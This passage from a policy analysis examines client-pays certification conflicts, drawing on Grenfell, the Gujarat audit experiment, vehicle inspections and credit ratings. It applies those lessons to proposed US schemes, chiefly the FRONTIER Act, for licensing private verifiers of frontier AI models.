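Some of these faults began before the sale. The inquiry found that BRE's work on external walls had suffered from unprofessional conduct and a lack of scientific rigour since 1991, six years before the sale. That year a fire climbed the cladding of Knowsley Heights, a tower block near Liverpool. BRE, then still part of government, investigated and missed important causes. Reliance on Class 0 was also government policy before 1997. Privatisation was also not the reason officials kept quiet about the 2001 test.

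The sale more plausibly explains BRE's advice to manufacturers and its wish to keep them as clients. It also changed how the government used the laboratory. The inquiry found that the housing ministry narrowed the questions it put to BRE and sometimes stopped investigations before they reached a conclusion. A government scientist can pursue a worrying result without a new contract if managers are willing, but a contractor usually answers the question the customer has paid for.

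The ministry was also short of people who could judge what BRE sent it. It left much of the responsibility for fire guidance to one fairly junior official, who had come from BRE, and did not supervise him properly. The FAA had a similar problem, with two technical staff for each Boeing programme, and so did the Coast Guard when it lost the inspectors who could overrule a classification society. In each case the state could still grant or refuse approval, but it had too few people with the expertise to judge when it should refuse.

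No similar laboratory stayed in government hands for comparison, so nobody can say how BRE would have behaved if it had not been sold. The evidence from before 1997 suggests that it would still have made serious mistakes, but it would have had less reason to help a manufacturer pass.

### The proposed single regulator

The Grenfell inquiry recommended one construction regulator to replace a confusing set of public and private bodies. The regulator would oversee building control, license contractors for high-risk buildings, and test and certify products itself. The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post-privatisation failings* describes this as replacing private certification with state certification, and notes that BRE might once have been able to test and certify products for the state.

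In February 2025 the government accepted all 58 recommendations, nine of them only in principle. It agreed to a single regulator but refused to let it test or certify products, saying this would create a new conflict of interest. A regulator that had certified a panel might be slow to admit that the panel was dangerous, as the FDA office that approved Vioxx was accused of being. But the government's choice leaves certification with bodies that manufacturers pay, which is the conflict the inquiry found. The regulator could reduce that conflict by choosing the test house or by retesting products bought on the open market.

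The government published its plans for the single regulator in December 2025. In January 2026 it moved the Building Safety Regulator, which oversees tall blocks of flats, from the workplace safety agency to a new body meant to grow into that single regulator. The remaining changes needed new legislation. Ministers have made their progress easier to follow by publishing reports such as the housing ministry's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Government Progress Report* (MHCLG, 2026) and a public dashboard, last updated in October 2026.

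Nobody has yet stood trial over the fire. By October 2026 the police had sent prosecutors files on 54 individuals and 20 companies and organisations, including the housing ministry, according to Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026).

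## What experiments show when the inspected firm pays

Measuring how much payment by the inspected firm matters requires comparing similar inspections under different payment arrangements, which the history of the Building Research Establishment does not allow. The best comparison is a randomised experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors whom factories chose and paid were reporting false results on a large scale. Studies of garages and factory auditors found similar problems, but were not randomised. The evidence on credit ratings is more mixed.

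### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, the factory hired and paid a private auditor, who visited in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state's Pollution Control Board. The safeguards looked strict, because auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for false reporting, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row.

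Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the Board to test a different arrangement. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, randomly chose 233 for the reform and left the other 240 with normal audits. The reform ran through 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

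- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

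Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some factories with normal audits, whose auditors did not know that this might happen. The results for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases, show how the normal auditors were cheating:

| Readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Normal audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by the auditor | 73% | 39% |
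| Found by the engineering colleges | 19% | 14% |

Under normal audits, 7% of the auditors' particulate readings were over the limit, compared with 59% of the colleges'. The auditors seem to have made up figures just low enough to pass. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings in normal audits falsely showed a factory within the limit. The reform cut that share by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly under the reform, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

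About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories with reformed audits. Part of that gap came from a few extremely dirty factories in the other group, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reduction was almost entirely in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

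The Board's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was just over the limit. More honest audits seem to have changed what factories did only where the Board was likely to punish the pollution.

### Which part of the reform worked

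Every factory in the reformed group got the whole package, and the sample was too small to test each part on a separate group. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for the package as a whole but only weak evidence for any one part. For example, it doesn't show whether a central pool would have helped if factories had still chosen their auditors.

Duflo and colleagues doubt that any one part of the reform would have worked well alone. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and made up the readings as before. If firms had kept choosing their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have attracted clients. At the old price, assigned auditors could not have covered the cost of an honest audit.

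Two findings hint at the effects of individual parts of the reform, though neither comes from random assignment. The pollution levels that auditors reported in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors in the normal group reported more accurately after the colleges had recently rechecked one of their factories, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

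Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the experimenters' own research centre. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the factory nor an official can influence the choice. The factory again pays the auditor, but at a fixed price. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the benefits might fade, for example if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

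### Garages that compete for drivers

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of the test. Since garages cannot compete on price, they can attract drivers by passing their cars, and then profit from years of repair work. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 testing sites from 2007 to 2010. They found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

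Each additional rival within a fifth of a mile raised a garage's pass rate by just under 0.1 percentage points, from an average of 93%, or roughly one extra pass for every hundred cars that should have failed.

Several details fit leniency better than the alternative explanation, that garages cluster in places where people look after their cars. Sites that tested only their owner's fleet, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when rivals were nearby. The effect was concentrated in cars built before 2001, whose test is easier to manipulate. Garages in their first year responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones, probably because they had few regular customers and could not offer an introductory discount.

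Competition had only a small effect in New York, but *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger one in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect vehicles in each area. About half of the areas had only one firm. When a competitor entered, older vehicles became nearly 10 percentage points more likely to pass their overall inspection at the existing firm. The firm's pass rate for the emissions test alone rose by about 5 points from 90%, so its failure rate fell by about half. Air pollution measured at nearby monitoring stations rose by about 20%.

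The effect was strongest where the new competitor ended a monopoly, and further entrants added little. Barahona and colleagues think New York already had so many garages that one more made almost no difference. Their study is better evidence of cause and effect, because it follows the same vehicles and firms before and after a competitor arrives. The rival ship registers of the early nineteenth century showed no similar grade inflation, but shipowners were not yet paying for them.

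Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area to a single firm, which would still have to compete for the contract. If that is politically impossible, the government could license several firms and assign each driver to one of them.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read its bond ratings. In July 1974 it began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, as its competitor Moody's had done four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. S&P was stricter than Moody's before the switch, and its ratings rose to match Moody's afterwards.

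Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in interest. They rose only where the issuer was likely to pay a higher fee or had more to gain from a better rating.

Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same changes at the two agencies and found that ratings paid for by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults and predicted them earlier. Companies that received more optimistic ratings also went on to earn higher profits. Bonsall's explanation is that a company tells more to an agency it has a contract with. In later work, summarised by Penn State, he and other researchers argued that agencies act responsibly to protect their reputations.

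More recent evidence is harder to attribute to better information. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. Under a 2005 loan to Disney, for instance, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, while a further downgrade to A- would have cost it up to about $225,000 a year. A one-standard-deviation increase in the cost of a downgrade made one about 26% less likely in any quarter, although an agency that cared only about credit risk would ignore that cost. Agencies were most reluctant to downgrade clients that were potentially more profitable to them.

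Herpfer and Maturana also looked at borrowers hit by a collapse in commodity prices, who could hardly hide their troubles, and found the same reluctance. The banks that made the loans seem to have charged more interest to allow for inflated ratings. Investors who bought the loans later knew the least and made less allowance for inflated ratings, so they probably lost the most.

Charging investors instead does not guarantee better ratings. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared one agency paid by investors with three paid by issuers, including S&P and Fitch. S&P was stricter and more accurate than the investor-paid agency, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that investors' own preferences can bias the ratings they pay for. For example, an investor who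 already owns a bond would not want it downgraded. Similarly, a business that has built its products on a frontier AI model might not want the model to fail an evaluation.

### Audits of supplier factories

Western brands often require their foreign suppliers to pass audits of working conditions. These audits can miss deadly hazards. In 2012, a few weeks after auditors certified a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits.

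*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the brand did. One large auditing firm did all the audits, so differences between strict and lenient firms cannot explain this result. But suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways from those that do not, so the study is weaker evidence on the effect of payment than the Gujarat experiment.

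Teams also reported fewer violations if one of their members had audited the factory before, or if the team had less experience or training. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors may come to see things as the factory's managers do, or may recheck the same problems and miss new ones. A regulator that changed who pays would still need to train auditors and rotate them, as Lloyd's Register eventually did with its surveyors.

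### How large a penalty would have to be

A government could leave the client-pays model alone and punish certifiers that it catches being lenient. An example with invented figures shows how severe the punishment would have to be. Suppose a developer pays a certifier $10 million a year and would normally keep it for five years, which is worth $50 million. If strictness adds 50 percentage points to the chance that the developer dismisses the certifier at the outset, leniency is worth an extra $25 million in expected fees. To deter it, the penalty has to satisfy this condition:

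penalty > expected gain from leniency ÷ chance of detection

| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5% | $500 million |
| 20% | $125 million |
| 50% | $50 million |

The calculation uses fees rather than profits, so it somewhat overstates the gain. Even so, a firm that earns tens of millions of dollars a year would go bankrupt before it could pay a $500 million fine, and raising the fine beyond what the firm could pay would add no deterrence.

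If a certifier lost its licence, as some American bills on AI verifiers would allow, it would lose every client at once. With ten clients like this one, it would risk losing $500 million in fees, so even a 5% chance of detection would roughly cancel the gain. The chance would have to be about 17% with three clients and 50% with only one. The threat of losing the licence is therefore weakest for a certifier that depends on one or two developers.

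Past settlements also give little reason to expect penalties to deter lenient ratings. S&P and Moody's reached large settlements with the American government over the inflated ratings they gave mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Herpfer and Maturana found that the agencies were just as reluctant after the settlements to make downgrades that would cost their clients money. Their test covered a different kind of debt, so the settlements may have had more effect on mortgage ratings.

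It may be easier to raise the chance of detection. If checkers independently repeat 20% of readings, there is an 89% chance that they will repeat at least one of the ten an auditor faked. A regulator can also reduce the gain from faking. If the client cannot dismiss the certifier, the $25 million gain disappears, and the penalty only has to outweigh anything else the client might offer, such as a bribe or future consulting work.

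### What carries over to frontier AI

Duflo and colleagues believe that all markets for outside audits have this conflict of interest, though they caution that their results may not apply to other industries. Their experiment included hundreds of factories and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers and few qualified evaluators, so some of the remedies would work differently.

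Assigning evaluators would still stop a developer from choosing a lenient one. But if there were only three or four, each would expect to deal with every developer again, and might hope for other work from them. The regulator would have to restrict that work as well. Reassigning evaluators every year would also be wasteful, because it takes time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to invest in learning about the client. The factory-audit study is a reason to limit the length of these assignments, or at least to change some team members between models.

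Repeat measurements would suit automated tests well because a second evaluator could put the same questions to the same version of a model within days, probably with less trouble than resampling a factory's wastewater. If the regulator rechecked only a fifth of reports, an evaluator that wrote two a year would have a 36% chance of facing any check that year, so the regulator should repeat part of every evaluation.

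Paying for accuracy is harder when the result depends on expert judgement. Two honest evaluators might disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and a bonus for agreeing would encourage each to guess what the other will say. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever commissions the inspection secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A state laboratory could do this by planting a known flaw in a test model and paying the evaluators that find it.

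The Chilean results are a reason to worry about competition among evaluators. A market with a few evaluators is more like a Chilean town than like New York, so letting developers choose between even two could cause most of the harm that competition does. A single evaluator would avoid this, but it would have no rival to expose weaknesses in its methods. That matters more here than in vehicle inspection, which is a standard procedure, because methods for testing frontier models are still developing. Licensing several evaluators and letting the regulator assign them seems the better option.

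Bonsall's findings suggest that developers may tell less to an evaluator they did not choose. A legal right to information would help, but an evaluator can demand only the documents and test results it knows to ask for.

Frontier developers are too few for a government to repeat the Gujarat experiment by dividing companies into two groups. Instead, it could randomly split the tests for each new model between an evaluator chosen by the developer and an assigned evaluator. A state laboratory would then repeat a sample of each evaluator's tests.

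## Bills that would license private verifiers of frontier models

The main American proposals for checking frontier models would let developers choose their own auditors, which Gujarat stopped factories from doing, and would control the auditors through government licences. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which six members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to retain a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge how well they manage catastrophic risks. Connecticut has set up a small pilot scheme. A Californian bill that would have offered certified developers protection from lawsuits failed in 2026.

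### The case for private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, uses the term "regulatory markets" for a system in which the government would license private regulators and hold them to safety standards, and developers would have to pay one of them for oversight. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, proposed a voluntary version. A developer that met the standards of at least one licensed body would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of a model, according to *Liability for Misuse of Models*. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's plan into model legislation, according to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay that opposes the approach.

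Supporters of these bills argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that a test written into law may soon be out of date. They therefore want the state to set the required outcome and leave the methods to specialists who compete for the work.

The point about expertise is only partly convincing, because the government would still have to decide which specialists to license, and an agency that cannot write good tests may not be able to judge theirs.

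Whether competition improves verifiers' methods probably depends on who chooses the verifier. Liverpool's underwriters, who paid for wrecks, set up a rival register for iron ships, and Lloyd's Register soon modernised its own rules. In Chile, drivers chose which firm inspected their vehicles, and a new competitor made the existing firm more lenient. Like the Chilean drivers, frontier developers would choose their own inspectors.

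Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promises that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter will be three separate entities. But Fathom's explainer for state legislators says that licensed independent verification organizations would develop the technical criteria. The government would set a broad goal, and the tester would decide much of what the builder must do to meet it. American electrical testing laboratories have less freedom, since they can all test against the same UL standards.

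A supporter writing in Fortune (2026) compares AI developers to Boeing, which would not be the only one to decide whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly. The 737 MAX weakens the comparison because Boeing's own employees did most of the checking, but a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) would at least be a separate company from the developer.

### Which companies the FRONTIER Act would cover

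The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) has three tiers. Its revenue and spending figures cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework; hire an auditor every year to check compliance with it |
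| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers above it in the table, so a very large developer would need two kinds of outside check. In the kettle factory example, the yearly auditor checks whether the factory follows its manual, and the IVO checks whether the manual is good enough. The yearly auditor would not need a licence.

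Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This would protect small companies as computing gets cheaper, but it could exempt a company that learns to build a dangerous model for much less money.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

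An IVO would judge whether the developer has reduced these risks enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh them. This is a loose standard. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year and has a 2% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion a year, so the model passes. If a second verifier puts the chance at 6%, the expected loss is $60 billion and the model fails. Nobody can estimate such chances precisely, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree by that much.

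The standard also has no upper limit on risk. A sufficiently useful model could pass with a chance of disaster that no aviation regulator would accept, and the people who benefit might not be those who bear the risk.

### From licence to report

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers. Each applicant would submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it would keep its methods up to date. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Conflict-of-interest rules would require verifiers to disclose who funds them.

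The bill avoids one of Europe's mistakes with medical devices, where the new rules took effect before there were enough notified bodies. Very large developers would have at least a year to comply after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO able to take on a client. But a single such IVO would start that period for all of them, so several developers could still be waiting for the same verifier.

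Once a developer had retained an IVO, the work would go in a cycle:

1. The IVO asks for whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems. The developer may impose narrow security rules, and the IVO must record any material limit on what it could see.
2. At least every six months, the IVO sends an assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It lists weaknesses and recommends corrective action, and a senior member of the IVO signs it.
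3. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or will do. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer sends the Under Secretary a response that includes the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment.

Sending the assessment to the developer and the government at the same time is a good rule, because the developer could not press for changes to a finished report before the government saw it. The developer could still argue with the verifier over drafts. The assessments would also cover models that the developer uses internally and never sells.

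Because a model can change a great deal in six months, the IVO would have to send a further report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or to check earlier findings. The bill would not require a developer to wait for an IVO's verdict before releasing a new model.

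The developer would have to respond to the IVO's recommendations, but the bill does not clearly require it to follow them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which may apply only to the verifiers. A developer that refused access or failed to respond would face fines of up to $1 million a day, but one that responded on time and explained why it disagreed might not be fined.

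Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, objects that oversight would begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep the evidence behind each assessment for five years, but it does not specify what a developer must record while training a model. An auditor may need such records years later. PIP's purchasing records, for instance, could have exposed its fraud because the company had kept them for ordinary business reasons.

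### The power to suspend a model

If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Only the Secretary could then order the developer to stop building, releasing or using the model, so the IVO's verdict would not be binding.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it based on new findings. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones up to ten years in prison.

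These powers are strong, but they apply only when danger is imminent. Suppose an IVO found that a developer's safeguards were too weak for the model's benefits to outweigh its risks, but nothing suggested that anyone was about to exploit those weaknesses. The model would fail the bill's standard but could stay on sale. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

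One advantage of leaving the final decision to the Secretary is that an IVO can report a danger without taking responsibility for shutting down a product worth billions of dollars. TÜV SÜD's engineers at Brumadinho knew that refusing to sign would close their client's mine at once, and a private verifier that could halt a frontier model would face similar pressure. The Secretary, however, is a political appointee and would come under pressure from the same AI companies.

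### The bill's progress

The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it does not appear to have moved since. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to amend and vote on the bill in September and to add rules on containing models. In mid-September the bill's supporters were still asking House leaders to act, according to the headline of *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

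### Why letting developers choose is the main weakness

Each very large developer would "retain" its own IVO. The bill would let a developer replace a strict verifier with a milder one without explaining the change. Under the EU's medical-device rules, by contrast, a manufacturer must disclose earlier refusals when it applies to another notified body.

The bill forbids a developer to make a yearly auditor's fee depend on the result but, oddly, contains no such ban for IVOs, whose judgement matters more. The Under Secretary could close this gap through the conflict-of-interest rules, which could also limit how long an IVO serves the same developer or require an IVO to tell the government why it lost a client.

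Banning fees that depend on the verdict would help only a little, because the larger reward for leniency is next year's contract. A verifier's independence from the AI industry is also hard to define when the industry is its main source of income. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes a sponsor as saying that the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. If three IVOs split six clients evenly, each would depend on two developers for nearly all its work under the Act.

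The power to demand extra assessments could reduce the problem if the government used it well. The wording seems to let the Under Secretary order a report from any licensed IVO, including one the developer did not choose. Routine use would resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat, and an IVO would know that a rival might recheck its work. But the bill provides for extra assessments when necessary and sets no minimum number.

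### Losing a licence over a bad verdict

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence after finding that a model the IVO had verified failed to reduce catastrophic risk enough. The only exception would be if the IVO showed that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure happened because the developer did not carry it out. An IVO would also lose its licence if it was no longer independent, departed seriously from its approved plan or relied on obsolete methods.

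This makes a lax verdict riskier for the verifier than it usually is under the client-pays model. The risk also doesn't depend on a catastrophe, since a model can fall short of the standard without hurting anyone, but somebody has to notice the shortfall. At the invented fee used earlier, $10 million a year from each client, a verifier with two clients would stand to lose $100 million if it lost its licence and to gain $25 million from leniency. The threat would deter leniency only if the chance of detection exceeded 25%.

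The government would need enough expertise to recognise when a verifier had misjudged a model, and supporters of the bills think it lacks that expertise. Without its own tests, it would learn of such mistakes mainly from accidents, leaks and rival verifiers.

The rule could also distort reports. Because an IVO is safe if it warned of the problem, it has a reason to list every weakness it can think of and recommend a remedy for each, so the important warning might be one of two hundred. Pressure from clients may keep reports shorter, but it would also push the IVO to leave out warnings that are expensive to act on.

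Revocation may also be too severe to use. If only two or three IVOs existed, revoking one's licence could leave several developers without a verifier. The U.S. Coast Guard harshly criticised the American Bureau of Shipping after *El Faro* sank but kept relying on it, partly because no replacement was ready. An Under Secretary in the same position might avoid making the finding that triggers revocation.

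A penalty smaller than the loss of a licence would be easier to impose. The European Commission, for example, can fine a classification society a share of its turnover. An IVO that knowingly misled the government would break the law and could lose its licence, but the fines in the FRONTIER Act's section on verification apply only to developers.

### Immunity from lawsuits

If a verified model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct. They would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had followed its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's rules could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct. Victims could not demand the IVO's internal documents before it had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

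The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. That definition requires something worse than recklessness, so the recklessness for which a French court held RINA liable over the *Erika* oil spill would not be enough. Any claim for pollution or property damage would also fail. If a model carried out a cyberattack that cost $20 billion but injured nobody, its verifier would owe the victims nothing, even if the verifier had lied in its report.

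Some protection from liability is reasonable. A verifier with $50 million in assets could not pay for a $20 billion disaster, and the threat of such a claim might keep careful organisations and their insurers out of the market. Immunity also makes it safer for verifiers to take on risky developers, which may need verification most.

Total immunity goes further than this argument requires. Congress could instead cap a negligent IVO's liability at, for example, five years of fees from the developer concerned. The IVO could insure against that amount, and its insurer would have a reason to ask about its methods. Under the current text, a careless IVO risks losing little besides its licence, so the immunity makes the weaknesses in the revocation rule more serious.

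The bill does not give developers a similar shield. Victims could still sue the company that built the model, under whatever law applied.

### How the state schemes differ

The state schemes that Fathom has inspired use certification mainly to affect lawsuits against the developer:

| Scheme | Who approves the verifier | What certification does for the developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | US Commerce Department | No legal shield; retaining an IVO is compulsory for the largest developers | In committee |
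| California's SB 813 | State attorney general | Shield from tort claims | Failed in 2026 |
| Connecticut's pilot | State consumer-protection department | Helps in court, without full protection | Enacted in 2026 |

SB 813 would have let a private organisation, accredited by the attorney general, set the standards a developer had to meet to earn a shield against tort claims, which are lawsuits for harm, such as those over negligence. This combines badly with the client-pays model. The developer would have paid for a certificate that reduced its victims' rights, so a lenient certificate would have been worth even more to it than usual.

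Connecticut may approve up to five IVOs for a pilot lasting several years. Its approach is closer to the one in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*, where Fathom's representative proposed a "rebuttable presumption" that a certified developer had met a heightened standard of care. A court would start by assuming that the developer had been careful, but a victim could produce evidence that it had not. This preserves a check on the verifier, since a trial might show that its certificate was worthless. The limit of five keeps the pilot small, but developers could still shop around among competing verifiers.

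AI Frontiers reports that Virginia has asked a state commission to study the private-verifier model. After SB 813 failed, California enacted two laws in September 2026 on designating verifiers and registering auditors.

The FRONTIER Act could undo part of this. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits of catastrophic risk. A state law requiring a frontier developer to hire an auditor would probably be barred. A law that only registers auditors might be allowed, because its duties fall on the auditors. "New" could mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones or only those that states adopt later.

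A June draft of the federal legislation would have banned some state rules for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The ban in the July version has no end date but covers fewer subjects. A single national standard would spare developers several overlapping audits. It would also prevent a stricter state from requiring its own verification if the federal scheme proved lenient.

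### Compulsory insurance as an alternative

AI Frontiers objects to letting developers select and pay the organisations that certify them, and proposes that the law require liability insurance instead. An insurer would risk its own capital on its judgement of a developer, so it would want an accurate assessment. It could charge a careless developer more, demand changes before renewing the policy, or refuse cover.

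Insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories and the early Lloyd's Register, and that precedent gives this proposal some support. But those insurers learned from frequent fires and shipwrecks, and AI insurers have almost no record of catastrophes to learn from.

To cover its expected payouts, an insurer must charge at least:

yearly premium = yearly chance of the loss × insured amount

For a catastrophe costing $100 billion, the premium would be $100 million if the yearly chance were 0.1%, and $1 billion if it were 1%. Insurers could not soon learn from experience which was right. A developer would have a 99% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe at the lower risk, and a 90% chance at the higher. Even if six similar developers all went ten years without one, that would be weak evidence, since it would happen 94% of the time at the lower risk and 55% at the higher. The models would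 also have changed greatly by then.

Competition would tend to favour the insurer that guessed the lowest risk, because developers could choose to buy from it. An insurer that guesses too low should eventually lose money, but these catastrophes are so rare that it could collect premiums for decades first.

Insurers also have limited capital. An insurer with $5 billion can lose no more than that, even if the damage is $100 billion. If damage on that scale has a 1% chance of happening each year, the insurer's expected yearly loss is $50 million, while the expected damage is $1 billion. Reinsurance, in which other insurers take on part of the risk, would raise the limit, but others would still bear the losses above it. Insurance would therefore give much better incentives to prevent a $500 million accident than to prevent the disasters that the FRONTIER Act is about.

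The market is still young. A LawAI essay, whose author works for an AI insurance start-up, names four start-ups and mentions a few specialist insurers. The author asks whether insurers will reduce harm by spreading good practice or merely use legal manoeuvres to shield customers from liability. Either approach can save an insurer money, and the legal manoeuvres may be cheaper.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, suggests making the leading developers collectively liable for catastrophic damage. These developers have far more capital than a specialist insurer and are better able to judge each other's work. Sharing liability would give each developer a reason to watch its rivals, but it might also lead them to agree to withhold embarrassing information from the government.

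If the developer's insurer chose the IVO from the government's list, the developer would no longer pick its own verifier, and the insurer would have a better basis for pricing the policy. The government would still need to set the standard for catastrophic risks, because the insurer would care only about losses up to the policy's limit.

### A central body to pay evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a central clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and fund their work. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies whose products they test, a problem the clearinghouse would address.

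Money for evaluation would be easy to raise. A company that just met the FRONTIER Act's threshold for "very large" would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so a 0.3% levy on that spending would raise about $10 million a year from that company alone. The bill already charges large developers a registration fee to cover the cost of running the register, so Congress could add a larger charge for evaluation.

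Changing who pays the evaluator would not be enough if developers still chose it. A lenient IVO would attract more clients, and the central body would then pay it more. Gujarat's reform also assigned the auditors and repeated some of their measurements, and a clearinghouse would be well placed to do both.

The clearinghouse would also have considerable power over the small profession of evaluators. An evaluator that criticised the clearinghouse's favourite test might worry about its next grant, and a government that disliked the findings could cut the clearinghouse's budget. Funding from a levy fixed in law would be harder to cut than a yearly appropriation. Letting evaluators accept some money from foundations would make them less dependent on the clearinghouse.

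Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would go further and have government examiners test models and inspect each developer from the start. Accredited private verifiers might help later, but only the government would impose binding consequences. The plan would build the public expertise that licensing requires, but the government would first have to hire the examiners.

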